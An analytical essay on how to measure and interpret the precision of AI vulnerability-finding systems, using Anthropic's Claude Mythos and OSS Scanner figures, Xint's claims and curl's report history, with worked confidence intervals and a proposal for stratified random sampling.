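| Reviewed but not confirmed | 432 | 367 | −65 |

The number of confirmed findings rose by more than the number of reviewed ones, which can't happen through new reviews alone. Even if the firms had confirmed all 1,368 newly reviewed findings, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. So at least 65 findings that were unconfirmed in August must since have been confirmed or removed from the count. Firms may have changed their verdicts, or Anthropic may have removed rejected findings when it cleaned up the duplicates. August's "reviewed" total may also have included findings still waiting for a verdict. Any of these could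 be legitimate, but much of the rise since August must come from changes to the status of old findings rather than from better models.

### Real bugs with the wrong severity

A firm can confirm that a bug exists and still think that the model overrated its severity. Anthropic's figures from May cover the two questions separately. Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical. The six firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these.

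| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

The first two rows add up to 1,587 real bugs, or 90.6%. When the model called a finding severe, the bug was real about nine times in ten, but it was both real and severe only about six times in ten.

Anthropic used the lower of these rates to project that the model would turn out to have found "nearly 3,900" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code, even if it found nothing more:

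6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

With the 90.6% rate, the same calculation gives about 5,600 real vulnerabilities of any severity. The lower rate was the right one for a claim about severe flaws. Both projections assume that the 4,450 unreviewed severe-rated findings would be confirmed at the same rates as the 1,752 reviewed ones.

A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had given a more flattering account of the model's severity ratings. They reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 manually reviewed reports, and came within one level in 98%. If this held for the remaining findings, they wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws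 was extrapolated from those 198 reviews. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that the public still didn't know how often the model had flagged code that was not vulnerable. The second objection seems to me more serious, because no sample of severity ratings, however large, could resolve it.

 The May figures went some way towards answering it, by showing that 9.4% of the severe-rated findings had failed review.

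The April and May results are hard to reconcile. If contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings in April, they changed at most 11%, but by May reviewers had moved 31% of the real findings (493 of 1,587) out of the top two levels. The April sample must have been unusual in some way, unless it consisted largely of findings the model had rated medium or low. That is unlikely because Anthropic was sending reviewers the most severe bugs first. The sample probably left out rejected findings too, because otherwise, with 98% of the ratings within one level, at most 2% of the reports could have been false alarms.

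By November the agreement looked as good as it had in April. Anthropic compares Claude's rating with the firm's for 1,868 findings in the ledger:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two agreed exactly on 88.0% and came within one level on 97.9%. Chance agreement would be about 46%, given how often each side used each rating, so Cohen's kappa is 0.78. But this comparison covers only findings that reached the ledger, which seems to exclude many disagreements. By May, reviewers had downgraded 493 findings from high or critical to something lower, but the November table contains only 57 such findings. Unless the firms later revised hundreds of ratings, most of the downgraded findings are missing from the table.

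The likely reason is that Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity bugs when it reports to maintainers. If a firm decides that a supposedly critical bug is minor, the bug is less likely to be reported and so to appear in the ledger. The 88% fairly describes the reviewed findings that Anthropic put forward. The 62.4% from May is more useful for deciding how far to trust a severity rating before review, though it is older and applies to one model.

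In the November table, Claude was least reliable when it rated a finding as critical. The firms agreed with 170 of those 302 ratings, or 56%. Overall agreement is much higher, mainly because both sides rated 1,079 of the 1,868 findings as high. The firms may also have known Claude's rating when they gave their own, since Anthropic wrote in May that reviewers "re-assess" severity. If so, some of the agreement may come from reviewers who saw no strong reason to change Claude's rating.

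### VulnCheck's cross-check

Maintainers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less than the firms did. In his September critique, Garrity looked at the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings in this group to medium or low.

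The direction of this result is convincing because it matches the May reviews. Its size is less certain because the findings are not a random sample. Many maintainers never provide a rating, which they typically do by publishing an advisory, and Anthropic preferred to report findings that looked severe. One side also put 91.5% of the cases in the top two levels, which left little room for the other to rate them higher, so even a rater who erred equally in both directions would seem to exaggerate.

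Anthropic says that maintainers often apply severity rules specific to their project, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. This could also reasonably explain some of the disagreement, and it's a reason to prefer the maintainer's rating when deciding what to fix first. Anthropic's policy, set out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is generally to defer to the maintainer when the two disagree.

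Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from such rules. In June, Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted the metrics behind each rating. Security teams usually calculate ratings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which derives a score from specific judgements, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first. The ledger shows that ratings differ, but without those judgements a reader can't see whether Claude misunderstood the flaw or only weighed its consequences differently.

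Garrity doubted the true positive rate, then 91.4%, partly because the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries, 245 of them withdrawn. He compared this to curl, where five reported findings yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

In the worst case, all 245 withdrawn entries were false alarms that the firms had wrongly confirmed and Anthropic was still counting as true positives. Subtracting them from the 4,576 confirmed findings would leave 4,331 out of 5,008, lowering the rate from 91.4% to 86.5%. That would still be far above the one-in-five result from curl.

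The real effect is probably much smaller. Some of the withdrawn entries may have been direct reports, which never entered the rate. Others may have described real bugs that were already known or that Anthropic had re-entered after an edit. A flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, may be an example. Garrity found it in the ledger in June as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, and the November dashboard lists the same security advisory under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic either replaced the entry or had recorded the bug twice, and the flaw was real in both cases.

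Later figures weaken the argument further. By November, according to EconoTimes, the ledger had 419 withdrawn entries, 1,654 duplicates and 217 fixed entries. The ratio of withdrawn and duplicate entries to fixed ones, which had worried Garrity, was now nearly ten to one. Most of that change came from Anthropic cleaning up its own duplicates. The ratio reflects record-keeping and how slowly projects release fixes, and is a poor measure of how many findings are false.

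His complaints about the record-keeping are better founded. In September the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched while the ledger listed 202 as fixed, and the counts of CVE and GHSA numbers differed from one list to another. By November the gap had widened, with 629 listed as patched and 217 as fixed. Delayed publication could explain some of these differences, since Anthropic's policy was to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Anthropic has filled other gaps. Garrity noted in June that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had publicised in April, and the November dashboard includes it.

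### What the hashes prove

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so for most findings the ledger shows a *hash* instead. Anthropic uses a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string.

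Anthropic writes up a finding, computes a hash of the write-up and puts the hash in the ledger. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the write-up, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. The write-up includes the project, the location of the bug, the technical details, the steps for reproducing it, the severity ratings from Claude and the firm at the time of hashing, and a separate hash of the proof of concept.

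If the strings match, the write-up is the one Anthropic committed to, so the company can't have lowered Claude's severity rating after hearing from the maintainer, or rewritten a vague suspicion to fit a bug somebody else found later. Once the details are public, other researchers can also try to reproduce the flaw and check whether Anthropic was right to confirm it.

The hash doesn't show that the finding is correct, because a mistaken report can be hashed too. It also doesn't show when Claude found the bug. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and says this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can prove that an entry existed on a given day only with a copy of the ledger that was saved by that day and contains the entry. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September, both times in bulk, so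 even the public "reveal" dates did not show when readers could first see a finding.

Withdrawn entries are harder to check. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger keeps the hash and the commitment date but never shows the contents. Readers can count these withdrawals but can't tell which were false alarms, duplicates or edited entries. Publishing even a one-word reason for each withdrawal would settle most of the argument over the 245.

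Readers also can't use the ledger to confirm the true positive rate, because the rate depends on the findings that the firms rejected as well as those they accepted. The ledger is for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so Anthropic has no reason to include the 367 findings in the November total that the firms reviewed and did not confirm. Anthropic does publish a hash of the data behind each dashboard update, which lets readers check that the figures on the page match the company's data file. They have to rely on Anthropic and the six firms for the accuracy of the file itself.

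For now, outsiders can read only a small part of what the ledger commits to. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings had passed its 90-day deadline without being published. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports. It will shorten the deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, to 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest.

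## How much does a checked sample say about the findings nobody has checked?

By November, security firms had reviewed about one in six of the candidates in Anthropic's record, and the 94.2% rate describes only those. The rate for the other 31,590 could be different for two reasons. The reviewed batch may be unusually good or bad by chance, which is *sampling error*, or it may differ systematically from the rest because of how it was chosen, which is *selection bias*. Checking more candidates reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce selection bias if they are chosen in the same way.

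### Sampling error

Two reviewers who each check 20 findings from the same list can get different rates even if neither makes a mistake, as with the invented tool in the first section. A *confidence interval* expresses this variation as a range around the observed rate. If many reviewers each drew a random sample and calculated a 95% interval from it, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true precision.

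The simplest formula for the interval is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the validation rate and *n* is the number of findings checked. It works badly for small samples and for rates close to 100%, and published validation rates are often one or the other. For 14 confirmations out of 17, it gives a range of 64% to 100.5%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this problem:

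limits = [ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 14 out of 17, *p* is 0.824, the expression before the ± sign is 0.937, and the one after it is 0.214. Their difference is 0.723 and their sum, calculated before rounding, is 1.150. Dividing both by 1.226 gives limits of 59% and 94%.

| Sample | Validation rate | 95% Wilson interval |
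|---|---|---|
| 14 of 17 | 82.4% | 59% to 94% |
| 1,726 of 1,900 (Anthropic, May) | 90.8% | 89.5% to 92.1% |
| 6,009 of 6,376 (Anthropic, November) | 94.2% | 93.6% to 94.8% |

Seventeen findings are too few to distinguish a system that is wrong 40% of the time from one that is wrong about 6% of the time. Anthropic's samples are large enough that the sampling error is small.

The May and November confidence intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise between them. The changes in what Anthropic counted are a better explanation. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, and it is calculated as if every verdict were correct.

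### Findings that are right or wrong together

The Wilson formula treats each finding as independent evidence, but findings from the same project often aren't independent. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a library accepts data from strangers, when only the administrator can supply it. The model might then report 30 flaws that all depend on this belief, and a reviewer who checked all 30 false alarms would learn about only one mistake.

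Findings of the same bug type may also tend to be right or wrong together, because a model may understand some types much better than others. On a benchmark of known flaws, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a precision for Claude Code of 40% on memory leaks, 18% on use-after-free errors and 17% on null-pointer errors. Two reports of the same bug are the extreme case, since they should always get the same verdict.

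Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an *effective sample size*, the number of independent findings that would carry as much information as the sample does:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of checked findings per project, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts within a project are. If ρ is 0, two findings from the same project are no more likely to share a verdict than two from different projects. If ρ is 1, each project's findings are either all real or all false.

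Suppose Anthropic's 1,900 reviewed findings in May had come from 190 projects, ten from each, and ρ was 0.2. The effective sample size would be 1,900 / 2.8, or about 679, and the interval would run from 88.4% to 92.8% instead of 89.5% to 92.1%. Even with this fairly strong similarity within projects, the interval would be less than five points wide. These values of *m* and ρ are invented. Outsiders can't calculate the real ones because Anthropic hasn't published the verdicts project by project.

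The ordinary confidence interval needs no adjustment if reviewers draw individual findings at random from the whole list and only want to know that list's precision. It is too narrow if they check whole projects at a time, or if someone uses the rate to predict how the system will do on a new project. For that prediction, 20 findings from each of five projects usually give a much less precise estimate than one finding from each of 100 projects.

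The number of projects is worth publishing alongside the number of findings. According to Help Net Security, the 97 severe findings that penetration testers assessed for Anthropic's OSS Scanner came from 48 projects. That is about two per project, a good spread for such a small sample.

Even a varied sample of open-source projects may be a poor guide to other code. Schneier on Security argues that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which includes widely used open-source software. A validation rate measured on Firefox or OpenSSL may therefore not hold for a bank's old in-house payment system.

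### How reviewers choose what to check

Anthropic prioritizes severe findings, and its figures from May show how much this skewed the checked sample toward them. The company gave separate figures for the candidates that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and subtracting these from the dashboard's totals gives figures for the rest. The results are approximate because Anthropic had assessed a few of the severe candidates itself, and the dashboard may not have counted those.

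| Claude's own rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 | 28% | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | about 148 | 0.9% | about 139 (94%) |

Reviewers had checked fewer than 1% of the candidates in the bottom row, which held nearly three quarters of the total. Echo, a software supply chain company, warns in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* that the 1,900 checked candidates were probably not a random sample. The article concludes that the 90.8% validation rate may show how good the best candidates were "and little else".

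Echo is right about how the sample was drawn, but the table gives no evidence that reviewing severe findings first raised the rate. Reviewers confirmed the lower-rated candidates at least as often as the severe ones. If each row's rate held for all the candidates in that row, the precision of the whole output would be 93.0%, slightly above the published 90.8%. One possible reason is that a model that misreads the code may report a critical flaw that doesn't exist, so some of the worst mistakes could be among the findings reviewed first.

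I wouldn't rely much on the 93.0%, though. Each reviewed candidate in the bottom row represents about 114 others, and Anthropic hasn't explained how those 148 were selected for review. Perhaps somebody picked them because they looked convincing.

How easy a candidate is to check may matter more than its severity. Anthropic's candidates include crashes and hypotheses. A crash comes with an input that a reviewer can run again, but to check a hypothesis about a missing permission check, the reviewer may have to set up the application, create two users and work out what each should be allowed to see. Anthropic doesn't say that its firms take the easy cases first, but a firm with a long queue and too few reviewers would be tempted to. Because crashes are more likely to be real bugs than untested hypotheses, checking them first would push the validation rate above the precision of the full list.

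Suppose a system produces 300 crashes, 95% of them real, and 700 hypotheses, 40% of them real. Reviewers who checked all the crashes and nothing else would report a rate of 95% from nearly a third of the output, but only 56.5% of the whole output would be real. Their estimate would be off by 38.5 points. If they had instead checked 50 of the 1,000 candidates chosen at random, their estimate would probably have been within 14 points of the true rate.

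Reviewers also lag behind the models. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Less than a month later, the dashboard had almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. The newest candidates are therefore mostly unchecked, and they may come from newer models or different projects than the candidates the firms have judged.

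### The limits for all 37,966 candidates

It is possible to calculate how good or bad Anthropic's whole output could be without assuming anything about how the firms chose. Let *q* be the share of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates that are real. Then:

precision = (6,009 + 31,590*q*) / 37,966

| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Precision of all 37,966 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% |
| 25% | 36.6% |
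| 50% | 57.4% |
| 75% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 99.0% |

The top and bottom rows are limits on the precision, and the arithmetic doesn't show where the true value lies between them. For the precision to be 15.8%, the firms would have had to review every real vulnerability and leave only false alarms unchecked, which is implausible. For it to be 99.0%, all 31,590 unchecked candidates would have to be real, even though 367 of the first 6,376 were not confirmed.

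Other evidence makes the bottom of the range very unlikely. Anthropic has sent thousands of unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, and some maintainers have praised them. Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. One maintainer's experience isn't enough to estimate *q*, but he would be unlikely to say this if *q* were near zero.

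The limits are 83 points apart, while the Wilson interval for the November rate is about one point wide. Quoting only the interval would greatly overstate how much anyone knows about the unreviewed candidates. More reviews of the same kind would help little. If the firms checked another 6,000 severe candidates and confirmed 94% of them, the interval would shrink to less than a point, but the limits would still be about 67 points apart.

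A random sample of 400 findings from the full list would give a far better estimate of precision, with a 95% interval extending at most about five percentage points in either direction. The firms had already done 16 times that many reviews by November.

### A rate for the top of the list

Other developers also check the severe findings first. Xint, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, advertises a "false positive rate" below 25%, meaning a false discovery rate. The company explains how it gets this number in *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026). Xint's researchers select the findings the system has flagged as moderate to high severity and try to build a proof of concept for each, which usually takes 15 to 20 minutes.

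Xint's system flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library, and rated 17 of them critical. A researcher confirmed 14 of the 17. Leano also gives the document software Ghostscript and the database Postgres as examples.

| Project | Severe findings tested | Confirmed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| Ghostscript | 21 | 17 | 19% |
| Postgres | 27 | 21 | 22% |
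| All three | 65 | 52 | 20% |

The three results are consistent with the advertised figure, but they don't establish it. The 95% Wilson interval is 12% to 31% for 13 false findings out of 65. The findings also come from only three projects, which the vendor chose as examples. But some of the 13 may be real flaws that the researchers couldn't trigger.

The bigger limitation is that no validation rate has been published for the 394 OpenSSL findings outside the critical group. The precision of the whole scan could be anywhere from 3.4%, if none of them are real, to 99.3%, if all of them are. Leano concedes that false positives may be unevenly distributed across severities, but replies that defenders and attackers care mainly about the most severe flaws. That is a reasonable defence only for customers who stop at the critical findings.

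The selection rule is also somewhat unclear. The method covers findings of moderate to high severity, but the OpenSSL figures cover only critical ones. If moderate findings belong in the rate, this example may leave out most of the sample.

### A better way to sample

Developers could publish a rate for their whole output without checking all of it. The usual method is *stratified sampling*, which divides the findings into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its size:

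estimated precision = sum over all strata of (findings in the stratum / all findings) × (validation rate in the stratum)

Severity, bug class and project are sensible ways to divide the findings, because precision is likely to vary with all three. A developer who has scanned hundreds of projects can't sample each one separately, but can group them by size or type and limit how many of the sampled findings come from any one project.

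The strata have to be based on information that exists before review. Anthropic records Claude's severity rating when the model first analyses a finding, but the outside firm's rating exists only for reviewed findings. Claude's rating is therefore the right one to sample by. Reviewers often lower it, but it doesn't need to be accurate to be useful for sorting candidates into groups.

Here is an invented system with 1,000 findings, of which reviewers check 200:

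| Stratum | All findings | Checked | Confirmed | Validation rate | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe memory errors | 200 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 190 |
| Other memory errors | 300 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 240 |
| Missing permission checks | 500 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 155 | 77.5% | 630 |

The raw validation rate is 155 / 200, or 77.5%, while the stratified estimate is 630 / 1,000, or 63%. The raw rate is too high because severe memory errors make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the findings. Its Wilson interval, 71% to 83%, doesn't include the stratified estimate.

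The stratified estimate has a margin of error of about 7.6 points either way. Most of this comes from the permission checks, which are the largest group and have the most mixed verdicts. If the reviewers had learned this from a pilot study, they could have divided the same 200 reviews into 21 severe memory errors, 59 other memory errors and 120 permission checks. The margin would then have been about 5.7 points.

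The developer should also decide in advance how to count findings that reviewers can't settle. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports to the curl project from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The maintainers had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed nine. Leaving out the nine gives a validation rate of 24%, counting them as false gives 18%, and counting them as real gives 44%. Readers would have good reason to distrust a rate if the developer chose how to count these cases after seeing the results. To avoid this, the developer could set a fixed deadline for verdicts, count any cases still unsettled as unconfirmed, and publish their number.

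Reviewers also shouldn't replace a difficult finding with an easier one. If the random draw picks a finding that takes two days to test, they have to spend the two days or record it as unsettled. Otherwise the sample will again favor findings that are easy to test.

Finally, the developer should publish the *sampling frame*, the list from which it drew the sample. For unpatched flaws, the public version could give only the number of findings in each stratum, how many the reviewers checked and how many they confirmed. Anthropic already publishes part of this on its dashboard, where readers can filter the totals by severity, including Claude's own rating. It could also publish a hash of the full list before each draw and then use a public source of random numbers to choose the findings. Once the flaws were safe to disclose, outsiders could check that nobody had removed inconvenient findings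 from the list or picked the sample by hand.

A developer can check a random sample and still review dangerous findings first, which is the right way to get them fixed. Anthropic could have used one of every sixteen reviews for a randomly chosen finding and the other fifteen for the dangerous ones. By November, it would have had verdicts on almost 400 randomly chosen findings.

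## Why do maintainers often see lower rates than developers publish?

Developers and maintainers usually calculate their rates from different sets of reports. A developer's rate covers the output of one system, run by people who know how to use it and checked by reviewers they have hired. Maintainers may receive some of that output, but they also receive reports from people who asked a model for vulnerabilities and submitted its answers unchecked. Lbath and colleagues note that the best systems reach expert-level precision, while maintainers receive large numbers of invalid reports.

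Both rates can be right because the maintainer's rate also counts reports from other people. Suppose a project receives 100 reports from a careful developer, of which 94 are real, and 900 from people who checked nothing, of which 45 are real. The developer's rate is 94% and the maintainer's is 13.9%. Of the 861 reports the maintainer has to reject, six came from the developer.

The two groups may also disagree about the same report, because a maintainer may not consider a bug a vulnerability even if a hired reviewer has confirmed that it is real. The records of curl, the data-transfer tool, contain clear examples of both effects.

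### How curl's rate fell and recovered

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published counts of the project's security reports for years. From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty through the HackerOne platform, paying roughly $500 for a valid report of a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but that the share was below 5% from 2025.

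| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First year, from April 2019 | 112 | 6 (5%) |
| The next four and a half years, to autumn 2024 | 365 | 67 (18%) |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 pace | 15–16% |

The second row is Stenberg's totals as of autumn 2024 (477 reports and 73 vulnerabilities) minus his first-year figures. Not every low rate can be blamed on AI, since curl's rate in the first row was about 5% before chatbots could write vulnerability reports. Offering money attracted people who ran a scanner and sent in the results. Others reported "information exposure" on curl's website, although the whole site was already in a public code repository.

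AI made this kind of reporting easier. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by early July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions to curl had turned out to be genuine and about 20% were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for machine-written reports of flaws that don't exist. If the curl team could have deleted all the slop unread, the rate would have risen only to about 6% (5 of the remaining 80 in every 100). The team therefore couldn't immediately identify most of the invalid reports as AI-written, though it often suspected that they were.

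The bounty gave people a reason to send in weak reports. The average award had been about $1,220, so even a 1% chance of success was worth about $12, and a model could write a report in minutes. The only penalty for a wrong report was some lost reputation on HackerOne, which the sender could reset by opening a new account. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, Stenberg tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried bans and public shaming. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

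The reports improved after curl, which had moved its reporting to GitHub and found this unsatisfactory, returned to HackerOne in March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the slop more or less disappeared and the confirmed share rose back to 15–16%. Almost every report still involved AI. The share describing a real bug that was not a vulnerability also rose, from 19% in the years to autumn 2024 to about 43% in 2026. In total, nearly 60% of the 2026 reports identified either a vulnerability or another bug in curl, compared with 35% in the earlier period.

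It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from ending the bounty, because models were improving at the same time. Stenberg asked other maintainers on Mastodon whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git and Python, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and it collected impressions instead of rates. Still, curl's decision to stop paying can't explain better reports at other projects, so better tools probably account for much of the change.

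Stenberg had also suggested in January that reporters might have found the easy flaws in the bounty's early years, which would lower the rate even if later reporters were just as careful. Later figures count against this as the main explanation. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 alone, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years.

curl's worst year may not have been typical either. HackerOne compared its programme with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply. Nobody has explained why curl attracted so many more bad reports. Its 5% is good evidence of how low a rate can go, but a poor estimate of what the average project received.

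### The five Mythos findings

In May 2026, curl received a report from a controlled source. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, and after delays somebody with access scanned curl on Stenberg's behalf. The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl team examined them for several hours and reached a different verdict, which Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, set out:

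- One was a real vulnerability, of low severity.
- One was an ordinary bug.
- Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings they reported.

"Confirmed" meant only that the model had rechecked its own findings against the source code. That check was unlikely to catch the mistake behind the three false positives. The model may have described curl's behaviour correctly, but it had overlooked what curl's developers promise users.

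Five findings are too few for a reliable rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for one out of five runs from 4% to 62%. Still, they are enough to show that the roughly 90% rate Anthropic published that month didn't carry over to curl's verdicts. If each finding independently had a 90% chance of meeting curl's standard, the chance of at most one passing would be less than one in 2,000. But the findings may not have been independent, since three failed for the same reason, and Anthropic's reviewers applied a different standard.

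Fixing flaws also lowers the precision of the next scan, even if the next tool is equally good. In curl, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Suppose a tool raises four false alarms whenever it scans a codebase of this size. If it also finds 36 real vulnerabilities, its precision is 90%. If other tools have already removed 35 of the 36, its precision is 20%.

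Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that many in the industry instead attributed the low count to curl's robust security. Both views are partly right. curl was an unusually hard target, but by 26 May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release.

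The same report described about twenty bugs that the model didn't class as vulnerabilities, with "barely any false positives". So the model was quite good at finding bugs but much worse at judging whether they were security problems.

### Real bugs, rejected as vulnerabilities

A larger test came in November. curl had joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and on 5 November it received 45 unreviewed findings at once, all claimed as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's system had rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. In Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the completed verdicts look very different from those on the old bounty reports:

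| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither | Share that were vulnerabilities | Share that were real problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 2019 to autumn 2024 | 73 | 92 | 311 | 15% | 35% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 40% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 91% |

By curl's standard, one in nine of the scanner's 45 reports described a vulnerability, a lower rate than the bounty hunters achieved. But 41 of the 45, or 91%, identified a real problem, which is close to the rates that Anthropic publishes. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's reviewers concentrate on severe findings and nobody outside Anthropic knows how they would have judged these reports. It does show that the rate can be low even when the reports come from a single company's scanner rather than from careless strangers.

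VulnCheck's earlier count, made when curl had published only 34 of the reports, listed six confirmed vulnerabilities. The final total is five, so either curl's maintainers reclassified one or the two counts included different reports. Stenberg described such a change in his weekly mailing, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. He had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then decided it was just a bug.

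curl has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says that models try strange sequences and combinations of curl's options, which real applications are unlikely to use, until something unexpected happens. Publishing a vulnerability advisory for such a case makes work for people around the world without protecting anyone. curl therefore now treats more of these reports as ordinary bugs, and some of the 36 might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. This change may explain part of the difference between 11% in November and 15–16% in the spring.

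Human experts don't remove the gap either. In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in collaboration with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. curl's maintainers treated one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. One in 22 is 4.5%, about the same as curl's rate in its worst year, although this batch was clearly better. Stenberg described the 22 as issues "with various degrees of severity", so the engineer may not have claimed that all were vulnerabilities.

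A low rate can also hide a valuable finding. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a use-after-free in how curl handles uploads, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. curl's team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third high-severity flaw curl had published since 2021. That report probably mattered more to curl's users than all 45 November reports.

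### Rates elsewhere

Few other recipients publish figures as detailed as curl's. Mozilla, which had asked for unvalidated crashes, gave CVEs to 20% of Anthropic's Firefox reports. Lbath and colleagues found that companies on HackerOne accepted 72% of XBOW's closed reports. On the same platform, curl confirmed fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025, so the platform evidently doesn't determine the rate. XBOW's figure covers reports from one company's system to many recipients, whereas anyone with an account could send the reports that curl counted.

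To spare maintainers from sorting through invalid reports, engineers in OpenAI and Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet programme reproduce each finding, check it against the project's documentation and threat model, and remove duplicates before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI says this is necessary because frontier models also produce many false positives. A validation rate measured after this filtering would make the model's raw output look more accurate than it is.

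Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. Like Mozilla's count of 271 Firefox vulnerabilities, these figures leave out rejected findings, so they don't give a validation rate.

### The cost of each real vulnerability

For maintainers, the practical meaning of a low rate is the time it costs them. If checking a report takes *t* hours on average, and a share *p* of reports is valid, then:

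checking time per real vulnerability = *t* / *p*

With one-hour checks, the results are:

| Share of reports that are valid | Hours of checking per real vulnerability | False reports per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 11% | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 94% | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Raising the validation rate saves the most time when the rate is low. Going from 5% to 15% saves more than 13 hours per vulnerability, while going from 50% to 94% saves less than one hour.

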